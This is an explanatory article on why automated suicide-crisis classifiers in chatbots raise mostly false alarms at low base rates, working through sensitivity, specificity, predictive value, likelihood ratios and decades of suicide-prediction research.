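# Base-rate limits on automated suicide crisis detection in chatbots

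## What do crisis detectors in chatbots look for?

A crisis classifier is a program that checks a conversation for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and flags it if it detects any. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use them because some people who come for help with homework or recipes also write about wanting to die. A flag can trigger anything from a banner with a helpline number to a message to a parent.

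ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Nearly all of them use it for reasons other than mental health support, and no clinician has assessed them. But Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, some of them in crisis.

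Crises are rare among chatbot users, and clinicians have struggled for decades to predict suicide even among their own patients. Given this, how accurate can a crisis classifier be, and what are the consequences of its false alarms? Should protection depend less on identifying individuals at risk and more on responses that everyone receives?

### One message, from reply to outside contact

Suppose a user who has lost their job spends an hour asking a chatbot for help with a household budget, then writes that their family would be better off without them. A clinician would take notice even though the message does not mention suicide. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, this belief contributes to suicidal desire. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) applies the theory to people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

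The chatbot's own language model responds first, writing a reply based on the message and the conversation so far. Anthropic shapes Claude's replies through a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any conversation on Claude.ai starts) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards appropriate answers). The company wants Claude to respond with compassion and point the user towards helplines, professionals or trusted friends and family. Other companies have made different choices. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies as of February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini would redirect a high-probability self-harm prompt to crisis resources and not continue the conversation, while ChatGPT would also offer grounding exercises (simple techniques for calming down). The model gives no explicit verdict on the user at this stage, so if it has recognised distress, this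 shows only in the wording of its reply.

A separate classifier does produce a verdict. Anthropic describes its version as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. Classifiers of this general type usually compute a score and raise a flag when it passes a threshold the company sets. The score depends heavily on how much text the classifier considers. The sentence about the family is weak evidence by itself but stronger after an hour on job loss and debt. Warning signs can also be spread across separate conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes addressing this with "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

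A flag on Claude.ai triggers a banner that offers the user a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call, or resources for their country. ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies these options. The user can ignore the banner. Anthropic's published protocol describes no response to automated flags other than the banner and a supportive reply.

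Some systems then escalate, which means taking any step beyond the chatbot's own reply, such as human review, an alert to a relative or a call to emergency services. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative in advance. The company notifies that person only after trained staff have reviewed the case.

This sequence is typical of the large general-purpose products but far from universal. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned four AI companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI) and reported that most of them failed to refer users to support when a chat turned to suicide or self-harm. Such a gap is now a legal problem in California, where the Legislature's *CA SB243* prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol against producing suicide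 and self-harm content, and requires them to publish details of that protocol.

### Present thoughts, imminent danger, later death

A chatbot's crisis detector could be meant to find any of three things: a statement of current suicidal thoughts, a state of imminent danger, or a later suicide attempt or death. Public discussion often confuses them, but whether a flag is right depends on which one the detector was meant to find. Showing a helpline banner also calls for different evidence than messaging someone's mother.

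Crisis detectors look for statements of suicidal thoughts, known clinically as suicidal ideation, which range from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Detection means recognising what a person is expressing now. It is the most tractable of the three tasks because the evidence is in the text, and a clinician can read the same conversation and agree or disagree with the flag. Developers still have to choose what counts. Anthropic's systems deliberately also flag people who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. A novelist who drafts a chapter about a character's death can therefore trigger the banner, which is correct by Anthropic's definition but a false alarm if the flag is taken to mean that the novelist is having suicidal thoughts.

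Imminent danger is a narrower target, and much of the evidence for it lies outside the chat. It depends on whether the person intends to act, how soon, what means are within reach and who else is at home. Text is a poor guide partly because a person at immediate risk may be vaguer than one at low risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tested chatbots on simulated users, gave each user one of four risk levels (none, low, high or immediate) and, separately, a low, moderate or high tendency to disclose. The researchers knew each user's true risk level because they had assigned it, but a company monitoring real conversations does not know the true level.

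Danger also changes quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range from passive ideation through active ideation, planning, intent and preparation to an attempt, and stress that people move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. A flag can therefore be accurate when the classifier raises it but out of date by the time a reviewer opens the case.

Trusted Contact comes closer to this target than a banner does, because OpenAI reserves notifications for talk of self-harm that may indicate "a serious safety concern", but this is still a judgement about a conversation. Anthropic's protocol says the company's automated systems look for expressions of distress and for moments when support resources might help. It also mentions methods for evaluating the "specificity and imminency" of suicide risk, but only for concerns that reach the company outside its normal automated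 detection, such as reports from users or third parties.

Detecting a later attempt or death means predicting what a person will do over the coming weeks, months or years. The text of a conversation cannot show whether the prediction was right. Somebody has to follow up with the person, and a chatbot company will seldom learn what happened. Very few people who have suicidal thoughts later die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

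The three targets lead to different answers for the sentence about the family from the person who lost their job. The sentence is worth flagging as a sign of possible suicidal thoughts. It doesn't show whether the person is in danger tonight, and a good next step would be to ask. A prediction based on it that the person will die by suicide would very probably be wrong, even if the person meant every word.

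### How to score a classifier

Once the target is defined, a classifier can be scored by counting its correct and incorrect classifications. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 conversations, 100 of which contain the target. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a population that has the condition or outcome in a stated period, so here it is 10%. This is far higher than on any general-purpose chatbot, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

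| | Real case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 855 out of 900, or 95%.
- A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on a non-case. There are 45, which gives a false positive rate of 5%.
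- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct: 90 out of 135, or about 67%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.

Sensitivity is calculated only from real cases, and specificity only from non-cases. Positive predictive value (PPV) is calculated from everything the classifier flags, which includes both, so it depends on how common real cases are as well as on the classifier. A company that reports only "95% specificity" leaves out how likely a given flag is to be correct, which is what a reviewer or a worried parent most needs to know.

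Changing the threshold changes all these numbers at once. A lower threshold lets the classifier catch more real cases but also produces more false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says in a footnote that the company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. Staffing can also limit how low the threshold can go. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, ran an automated check several times on each conversation. In September, a single positive run out of four sent a conversation to clinicians. By December, the researchers required three out of four, because the looser rule had produced more false positives than the clinicians could sustainably review.

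The bottom-left cell, real cases that nobody flagged, is the hardest to fill in because a company that checks only flagged conversations will never see them. The Ash researchers drew 600 conversations at random from the full set and had clinicians read them without knowing what the automated systems had decided. This is the right way to find statements of suicidal thoughts that the systems missed, but it cannot identify people who had such thoughts and didn't mention them in the chat.

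### How common are the conversations?

The most widely used estimates come from OpenAI's October 2025 post. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

OpenAI's figures amount to about one in 670 weekly users and one in 2,000 messages. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because the first counts people and includes only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the second counts messages and also includes implicit signs and ideation without a plan. Neither gives the share of users who have suicidal thoughts, since many people never mention them to a chatbot. The weekly user figure also can't be scaled up to a year, because OpenAI did not report how much the same people recur from week to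 week.

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied the 0.15% rate to the 800 million weekly users of the time and got 1.2 million people a week. With 900 million users, the same rate would give 1.35 million. The article described the 1.2 million as people whose conversations indicate that they "are considering taking their own lives". That goes further than OpenAI's wording, which refers to indicators of *potential* planning or intent, and it treats a detector's output as a fact about people's minds.

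The estimates come from OpenAI's own detectors, and the post gives no sensitivity, specificity or margin of error for them. If the system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not cases, a specificity of 99.9%, those errors alone would flag about 0.1% of users, two-thirds of the published figure. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI may have corrected for both kinds of error, but an outsider cannot check. The company calls the numbers initial, warns that they may change materially, and notes that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the result. It seems safest to treat 0.15% as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

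No company appears to have published a newer figure. OpenAI's February and May 2026 updates don't include one, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 0.15%.

Estimates from different organisations are hard to compare. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that published figures on mental health and chatbots "diverge sharply", and suggest that this may be because they use different definitions. They contrast OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI chatbots as companions. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, they propose reporting three tiers separately: crisis or high-risk exchanges, requests for help framed in clinical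 terms, and broad emotional use.

According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 243, operators of companion chatbots must report every year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. These reports may eventually provide more data, but the counts will include repeat referrals and false alarms, so they will measure how often the systems responded rather than how many people were in crisis.

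## Why can an accurate detector be wrong most of the time?

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that is right, a million users would include 1,500 real cases and 998,500 people who are not cases. A hypothetical crisis classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which most people would call accurate, would flag 1,350 of the real cases and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of everyone else, or 9,985 people, so only 11.9% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

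A classifier with the same sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise the same 1,350 correct flags but only about 1,000 false ones, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 57.5%. Across 900 million weekly users, the first classifier would produce about nine million false alarms a week and the second about 900,000.

False alarms outnumber correct detections because they come from a much larger group. An error rate of 1% among 998,500 people produces 9,985 false alarms, while detecting 90% of 1,500 people produces only 1,350 correct detections. Better sensitivity therefore barely helps. If the first classifier caught every case, its PPV would rise only from 11.9% to 13.1%.

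In its footnote on recall and false positives, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". At that base rate, the first classifier would flag about 111 healthy people for every sick one.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The calculation is easier to carry from one population to another when it uses odds, which compare the number of cases with the number of non-cases. A base rate of 0.15% means odds of 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. The classifier flags a share of the cases equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the non-cases equal to its false positive rate. The odds among flagged users are therefore:

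(cases × sensitivity) ÷ (non-cases × false positive rate)

This splits into two factors, cases ÷ non-cases and sensitivity ÷ false positive rate. The first is the odds before the flag. The second is the positive likelihood ratio (LR+), which measures how many times more often the classifier flags a case than a non-case. So:

odds after a flag = odds before × LR+

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends this method, the odds form of Bayes' rule, as the simpler way to work out a PPV. The first classifier has an LR+ of 90% ÷ 1%, or 90. Multiplying odds of 1 to 666 by 90 gives about 1 to 7.4, equivalent to the PPV of 11.9% found above.

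The same rule gives the LR+ a detector needs. For a flag to be right half the time, the odds after it must be 1 to 1, so the LR+ must be 666. With 90% sensitivity, the false positive rate can be no more than about 0.135%, or one non-case in 740. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does the same calculation for the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest. To be right half the time, a flag needs an LR+ of 9 when the base rate is 10%, 19 when it is 5% and 99 when it is 1%. The courts' tools seem to reach between 2 and 6. The limit applies to any method of sorting people into two groups, including human judgement.

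Rescaling the scores does not solve this problem. A company might adjust its classifier so that one in five users who score 20% really is a case, but Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps users in the same order leaves the LR+ at each threshold unchanged. To raise the LR+, the classifier has to separate cases from non-cases better, which usually takes more informative evidence.

The next table keeps both classifiers fixed, with 90% sensitivity, and changes only the population.

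| Base rate | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.15% | 11.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The top row matters because developers often test on samples that are half cases and half non-cases. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues warn that high PPVs in some suicide prediction studies may be an artefact of this design. A developer could truthfully report a PPV of 99% on such a sample for a classifier whose flags are wrong seven times out of eight in use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), which describes a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily, addresses this by projecting the PPV for a range of crisis-message prevalences.

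In reality, sensitivity and specificity would vary from row to row. People who use a mental health chatbot probably write about despair more often than people who want recipes, whether or not they are suicidal, so the same classifier would probably have lower specificity for the mental health chatbot.

A base rate also depends on the period it covers, because fewer suicides occur in a shorter period. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modelled predictions for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. For each correct prediction of suicide, there would be about 77 false positives over a year, about 660 over a week, and about 4,600 over a day. The daily figure is rough because no measured daily suicide rate was available. The most drastic decisions, such as whether to send an ambulance tonight,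 concern the shortest periods.

### An argument from the 1950s

Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) later illustrated those limits in a study that followed 4,800 inpatients. Many measures correlated with later suicide or suicide attempts, but the researchers could not use them to predict individual cases.

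A year after Rosen's paper, Meehl and Rosen (1955) wrote in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that any psychological test, to be efficient, must lead to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone would.

The first classifier fails this standard. A program that never flags anyone is right about 998,500 users in a million, an accuracy of 99.85%. The classifier is right about 989,865, or 98.99%, so it is less accurate than never flagging anyone. The version with 99.9% specificity passes, with an accuracy of 99.89%. Compared with never flagging, a classifier gains one correct decision for each real case it flags and loses one for each false alarm. For a rare condition, the standard therefore amounts to a PPV above 50%.

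This rule is too strict for crisis detection because it treats missing a suicidal user and showing an unnecessary helpline banner as equally bad. A sensible threshold would account for how much worse the first error is. But the rule does show that "99% accurate" is uninformative when the condition is this rare.

Meehl and Rosen also complained that most tests were difficult or impossible to evaluate, partly because "base rates are virtually never reported". They noticed that psychologists tended to treat the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy, a mistake that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later took up. Someone makes the same mistake on hearing that a classifier flags 90% of people in crisis and concluding that 90% of the people it flags are in crisis; for the first classifier, the true figure is 12%.

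### Moving the threshold

A company cannot turn the first classifier above into the second by raising its threshold, because a higher threshold also misses the real cases that score between the old threshold and the new one.

How many it loses depends on how the scores are spread. As an illustration, suppose the scores of cases and of non-cases each follow a bell curve of the same width, far enough apart that one threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Other thresholds would then give these results per million users, in round numbers:

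| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 40 | 50,000 | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 150 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 70% | 450 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 99.99% | 46% | 820 | 100 | 87% |

In the third row, the classifier raises about 9,000 fewer false alarms than in the second but misses about 300 more people in crisis. That might be a good trade if a flag sends a message to a relative, and a bad one if it only shows a banner. In the last row, most flags are correct, but the classifier misses more than half of the people in crisis.

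All four rows describe one classifier, so they share the same area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which developers often report first. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

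The classifier in the table has an AUC of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1, but its PPV ranges from 3% to 87% depending on the threshold. At a base rate of 0.15%, performance at false positive rates of around 0.1% or less matters most, and that part of the ROC curve contributes almost nothing to the area under it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a classifier with 90% sensitivity at 99.9% specificity would have an AUC of 0.999. That is only 0.004 higher, but at 90% sensitivity it raises the PPV from 12% to 57%.

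The AUC stays the same when the condition becomes rarer, but the PPV falls. For a model with an AUC of 0.70, Pollanen gives approximate PPVs of 70% when half the population are cases, 25% when a tenth are, and 10% when 3% are. In suicide research, the review by Spittal and colleagues reports AUCs of 0.69 to 0.93 alongside PPVs of 6% to 17%.

Some researchers conclude that the AUC is misleading for rare conditions and prefer the area under the precision–recall curve. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that the AUC correctly measures how well a model ranks people, but that it was never meant to show whether the model is useful and no AUC value could show that. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) likewise argues that the AUC means the same thing at any base rate, and that the area under the precision–recall curve is not always the better choice.

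Neither area under the curve gives the number of false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for spotting early cancerous changes in the gullet, warns that even a low false positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms at real-world prevalence. For a crisis classifier, publishing the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, together with the base rate, would be more useful.

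### A hundred messages, fifty-two weeks

In the worked example, each user was tested once, but a classifier that scans live conversations may test the same person many times. Suppose it checks every message with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a user who is not suicidal sends 100 messages. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the messages is flagged is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The classifier would therefore falsely flag about 9.5% of such users at least once.

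If all one million users each sent 100 messages, the classifier would wrongly flag about 95,000 people, while there would be at most 1,500 real cases. Even if it caught every case, fewer than 2% of the users it flagged would be real cases. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of users, the company would need a false positive rate of about one message in 100,000.

A classifier's errors tend to cluster by user, because whatever misleads it about one message is likely to mislead it about the next. A novelist working on a chapter about a suicide may set off a dozen false alarms in an afternoon, while someone who only asks for recipes may send thousands of messages without one. In the extreme case, where the classifier is either always wrong about a user or never wrong, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of users however many messages they sent. The real figure will usually fall between 0.1% and 9.5%, and a company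 can find it only by counting the users wrongly flagged as well as the messages. Clustering reduces the number of people affected, but those people get false alarms repeatedly.

False flags add up over weeks in the same way. With 99% specificity per week and independent errors, a classifier would wrongly flag 41% of regular users at least once a year. With 99.9% specificity, it would wrongly flag 5%. An unneeded banner once a year is a small nuisance, but a mistaken message to a parent is more serious.

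Repetition helps the classifier catch real cases too, since someone in crisis who writes several troubled messages gives it several chances. But misses also cluster, because a person who hints at suicide in a way the classifier doesn't recognise will probably go unnoticed each time.

A company can also cut false alarms by requiring repeated tests to agree, as the Ash audit did. But running the same program on the same text tends to repeat its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Under Bayes' rule, a second positive result multiplies the odds again, by the second test's LR+ among users the first test flagged. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, that LR+ is close to 1 and the second test adds almost nothing. A human reviewer can therefore be more useful than another run, because they may notice different things.

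### Measuring something rare

The calculations so far treat the base rate, sensitivity and specificity as known. A company has to estimate all three, which is hard because suicidal crises are rare.

A company can estimate the base rate by counting flags and subtracting the expected false alarms, but a small error in its assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. The first classifier flags 1.13% of users, most of them wrongly. If the company believes its specificity is 99.1% when it is really 99.0%, it will estimate a base rate of 0.26% instead of the true 0.15%. If it believes the specificity is 98.9%, it will estimate 0.04%. Even if clinicians checked 10,000 non-cases by hand, the margin of error on specificity would be about 0.2 percentage points either way, twice the error in either example.

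Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires real cases. To find 100 of them by random sampling at a base rate of 0.15%, clinicians would have to read a week of conversations from about 67,000 users. If the classifier caught 90 of those 100, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%.

The Ash audit used only 600 randomly chosen conversations to estimate how often a suicidal or self-harming user received crisis resources from neither the classifier's banner nor the chatbot's reply. *Beyond Simulations* reports an upper bound on these failures, calculated with the "rule of three". If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, the bound is 0.5% of all conversations.

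This bound is somewhat useful for a mental health chatbot, where suicidal talk is presumably fairly common. On a general-purpose chatbot, where perhaps 0.15% of conversations would be real cases, a system could miss every one of them and still get the same result.

Developers make up for the shortage of cases by collecting or writing difficult examples. OpenAI says that because the relevant conversations are so rare, it also tests its models before release on conversations chosen to provoke bad replies. It warns that the error rates from these tests do not represent average traffic. Such tests can show whether a new version handles hard cases better than the old one, but they cannot measure PPV in ordinary use because the developer decides how many real cases the test contains.

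### The "double whammy"

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) argue in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that low prevalence makes a good model hard to build and makes even a good model look poor. They write mainly about predicting suicide deaths, which affect fewer than 1% of people in most populations.

Studying a rare outcome requires a large sample. Suppose a risk factor doubles the risk of an outcome that otherwise affects 1% of people. To detect the effect reliably, researchers need more than 5,000 people if half the population has the factor, and more than 14,000 if only a tenth has it. A model that combines many factors needs far more people, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten outcome events per factor. One machine-learning study examined 2,978 risk factors with only 222 suicide events, when the rule required nearly 30,000.

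More data would not remove the limit set by a low base rate. To raise a person's estimated risk from 1% to 10%, a tool needs a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 11; reaching 25% takes 33, and reaching 50% takes 99. Fanshawe and Fazel reach the same conclusion using relative risk, which is the risk among people with a factor or combination of factors divided by the risk among people without it. At a prevalence of 1%, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50% requires a relative risk of at least 50, and considerably more if the tool must also catch a reasonable share of cases. Relative risks this large are rare in epidemiology.

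One way to raise the PPV is to predict a more common outcome, such as self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Crisis classifiers in chatbots do something similar when they look for what a person is expressing now. But this changes what a correct flag means, and Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that clinicians will change their practice for an outcome they do not consider clinically meaningful.

They also argue against dismissing a model just because its PPV is low. A tool that moves someone's estimated risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% gives a clinician useful information, provided the clinician goes on to assess the person. It may point to things that treatment can change, such as suicidal thoughts or a recent lapse in taking medication. It may also be a reason to draw up a safety plan with the person, which is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps, contacts and ways to make their surroundings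 safer. A safety plan takes little effort and does little harm if the person doesn't need it.

By this reasoning, the first classifier is more useful than its PPV of 11.9% makes it seem. A flag raises the probability that a user is a real case from about one in 670 to about one in eight. That is ample reason for the chatbot to ask how the person is doing, but a poor reason to phone their family.

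Fanshawe and Fazel recommend prediction tools only as an aid to decisions, and they point out that some effective forms of suicide prevention need no risk assessment. They also defend modestly accurate predictions on the assumption that a clinician will follow up with the patient, but in a chatbot the only follow-up to a flag may be a banner.

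## How well have clinicians and algorithms predicted suicide?

Rosen's 1954 warning was based on arithmetic, and the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny tested it on patients in the 1983 study mentioned earlier. The 4,800 inpatients were men on their first admission to the Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. Pokorny assessed them with a wide set of rating scales and classed 803 as high-risk because they had a combination of risk factors. The table below is based on the five-year results given in *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017).

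| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The high-risk men died by suicide at about four times the rate of the others, so the classification had some predictive value. But 96.3% of the high-risk labels were false positives, and more than half of the suicides occurred in the lower-risk group. Sensitivity was 45% and specificity was 84%, giving a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of about 2.7.

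Pokorny thought missed cases were inevitable, because patients sometimes hide their plans and their circumstances change. Pokorny wrote that "we might tolerate 50% false negatives" if the test raised no false alarms. But the real tests would have labelled up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% were, which Pokorny considered unworkable.

Later studies had similar trouble. Goldstein and colleagues followed 1,906 patients with mood disorders, 46 of whom died by suicide, and their model classified none of the 46 as high-risk. US Army researchers did better with far more data. They studied 53,769 psychiatric hospital discharges and used machine learning to pick 20 predictors out of 421. The 5% of discharges with the highest predicted risk accounted for 36 of the 68 suicides over the following year, but only 1.3% of the discharges in that group were followed by a suicide.

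Nielssen and colleagues call these results "eerily familiar". That description fits the false alarms but understates the Army model's performance. The model's LR+ is about 11, four times Pokorny's, but its positive predictive value (PPV) is only about a third of Pokorny's. This is because the Army study covered one year rather than five, so its base rate was 0.13% rather than 1.4%. Comparing PPVs across studies is therefore a poor way to judge which method is better.

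### Risk factors, clinicians and questionnaires

Franklin and colleagues (2017) looked for better risk factors than Pokorny's in a meta-analysis of 365 longitudinal studies, covering 16 types of factor, from demographics and diagnoses to biomarkers. According to Teismann and colleagues' summary, no factor predicted suicide attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years despite immense growth in research.

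Teismann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study that asked more than 80,000 people how often they had recently thought of being dead or harming themselves. Over four years, about one in 3,000 of those who answered "not at all" died by suicide, compared with ten in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts nearly every day. Even among people with near-daily thoughts, 99.7% did not die by suicide during that time.

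Franklin's result is limited because, as Teismann and colleagues also point out, no therapist judges a patient by one or two factors. In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) examined assessments that combine several factors. They pooled 37 studies, with 53 samples, that followed psychiatric patients or people who had attempted suicide. Of the 315,309 people in these studies, 3,114 died by suicide.

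Over an average follow-up of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of lower-risk patients. Pooled sensitivity was 56%, so almost half of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups. Together with a specificity of 79%, this implies an LR+ of 2.7, the same as Pokorny's.

The methods had not improved over the 40 years that the studies spanned. The odds of suicide were 4.9 times as high for high-risk patients as for the rest in samples published before 2000, and 4.6 times as high in later samples. Combining many factors did not help much either. The overall odds ratio was 4.8, similar to the ratios that other meta-analyses had found for single factors such as depressed mood or hopelessness.

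Large and colleagues urge great caution about their pooled figures. Results varied widely between studies, for reasons they could not explain. Studies with weak results also seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the odds ratio to 3.2. Treatment, on the other hand, could have made predictions look less accurate than they were. If extra care prevented suicides among patients rated high-risk, some correct predictions would have been counted as false alarms. No study in the meta-analysis measured how often this happened.

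The meta-analysis also left out clinicians' everyday informal judgements. Another meta-analysis, by Woodford and colleagues, included them, but it covered self-harm after hospital discharge, not suicide. According to Teismann and colleagues, clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who went on to harm themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high-risk did not harm themselves. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2019) reports an Australian comparison in which clinicians using a checklist had an AUC of 0.58 for identifying patients at high risk over the next three months. A statistical model built on health records had an AUC of 0.79, so algorithms, though imperfect, may predict better than clinicians do.

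Clinicians often supplement their judgement with questionnaires. Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) reviewed these for the Swedish health technology agency in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*. They found 35 suitable studies and discarded 14 with a high risk of bias. The remaining studies covered 15 instruments, none of which met the review's standard of sensitivity above 80% and specificity above 50%. The table shows four of them, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published figures.

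| Instrument | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | Attempt | 97% | 20% | 1.2 |
| SAD PERSONS Scale | Attempt | 15% | 97% | 5.0 |
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | Suicide | 89% | 42% | 1.5 |
| PHQ-9 suicide question | Suicide | 80% | 70% | 2.7 |

The Manchester rule identifies nearly all true cases, but only because it flags nearly everyone. The SAD PERSONS Scale flags few people and misses 85% of those who go on to attempt suicide. The single question about suicidal thoughts from the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, came close to passing, but that result comes from one study with 46 deaths, and the question's true sensitivity could be as low as 66%.

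An instrument that just passed, with 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, would have an LR+ of 1.6, which would raise a 1% risk to only 1.6%. The PPVs in the review were mostly between 1% and 13% for suicide and between 7% and 40% for attempts, which are more common.

### Fifty-three machine-learning studies

Machine learning seemed promising because an algorithm can weigh hundreds of details from a medical record at once. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, published between 2015 and 2025, that used it to predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. Together, the studies analysed 35 million records and 249,000 such events. The review excluded studies that relied on patients' own reports of attempts or predicted only suicidal thoughts.

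The two main study designs need separate treatment. A cohort study takes a group of patients and follows all of them, including the great majority who never harm themselves. A case-control study starts with people who are known to have harmed themselves or died by suicide and adds a comparison group of the researchers' choosing. Spittal and colleagues pooled results wherever they had at least five estimates:

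| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. The only high sensitivity in the table comes from case-control studies.

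The PPVs in the table are lower than those in many of the original papers because Spittal and colleagues recalculated them using base rates from the cohort studies (0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either). Case-control samples have the artificially high base rates described earlier because the researchers choose how many controls to recruit. For example, Cansel and colleagues (2023) compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, and the patients made up 45% of the 218 people compared. The model had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 88%, so its PPV in this sample was 84%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2.1%, the PPV would be about 12%.

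Case-control studies can also inflate sensitivity and specificity, because distinguishing a patient who has just attempted suicide from a healthy volunteer is much easier than distinguishing that patient from others in the same ward with the same diagnosis. Hospital clinicians need to make the second distinction, since the people they assess are patients.

In the pooled results for self-harm, however, the two designs have almost the same LR+ (9.2 and 9.4). When Spittal and colleagues applied the same base rate to both, the PPVs were also almost identical. This suggests that the high PPVs in case-control papers come mainly from the artificial base rate. Sensitivity still differs greatly between the designs (82% against 46%), although some of that gap may reflect different thresholds.

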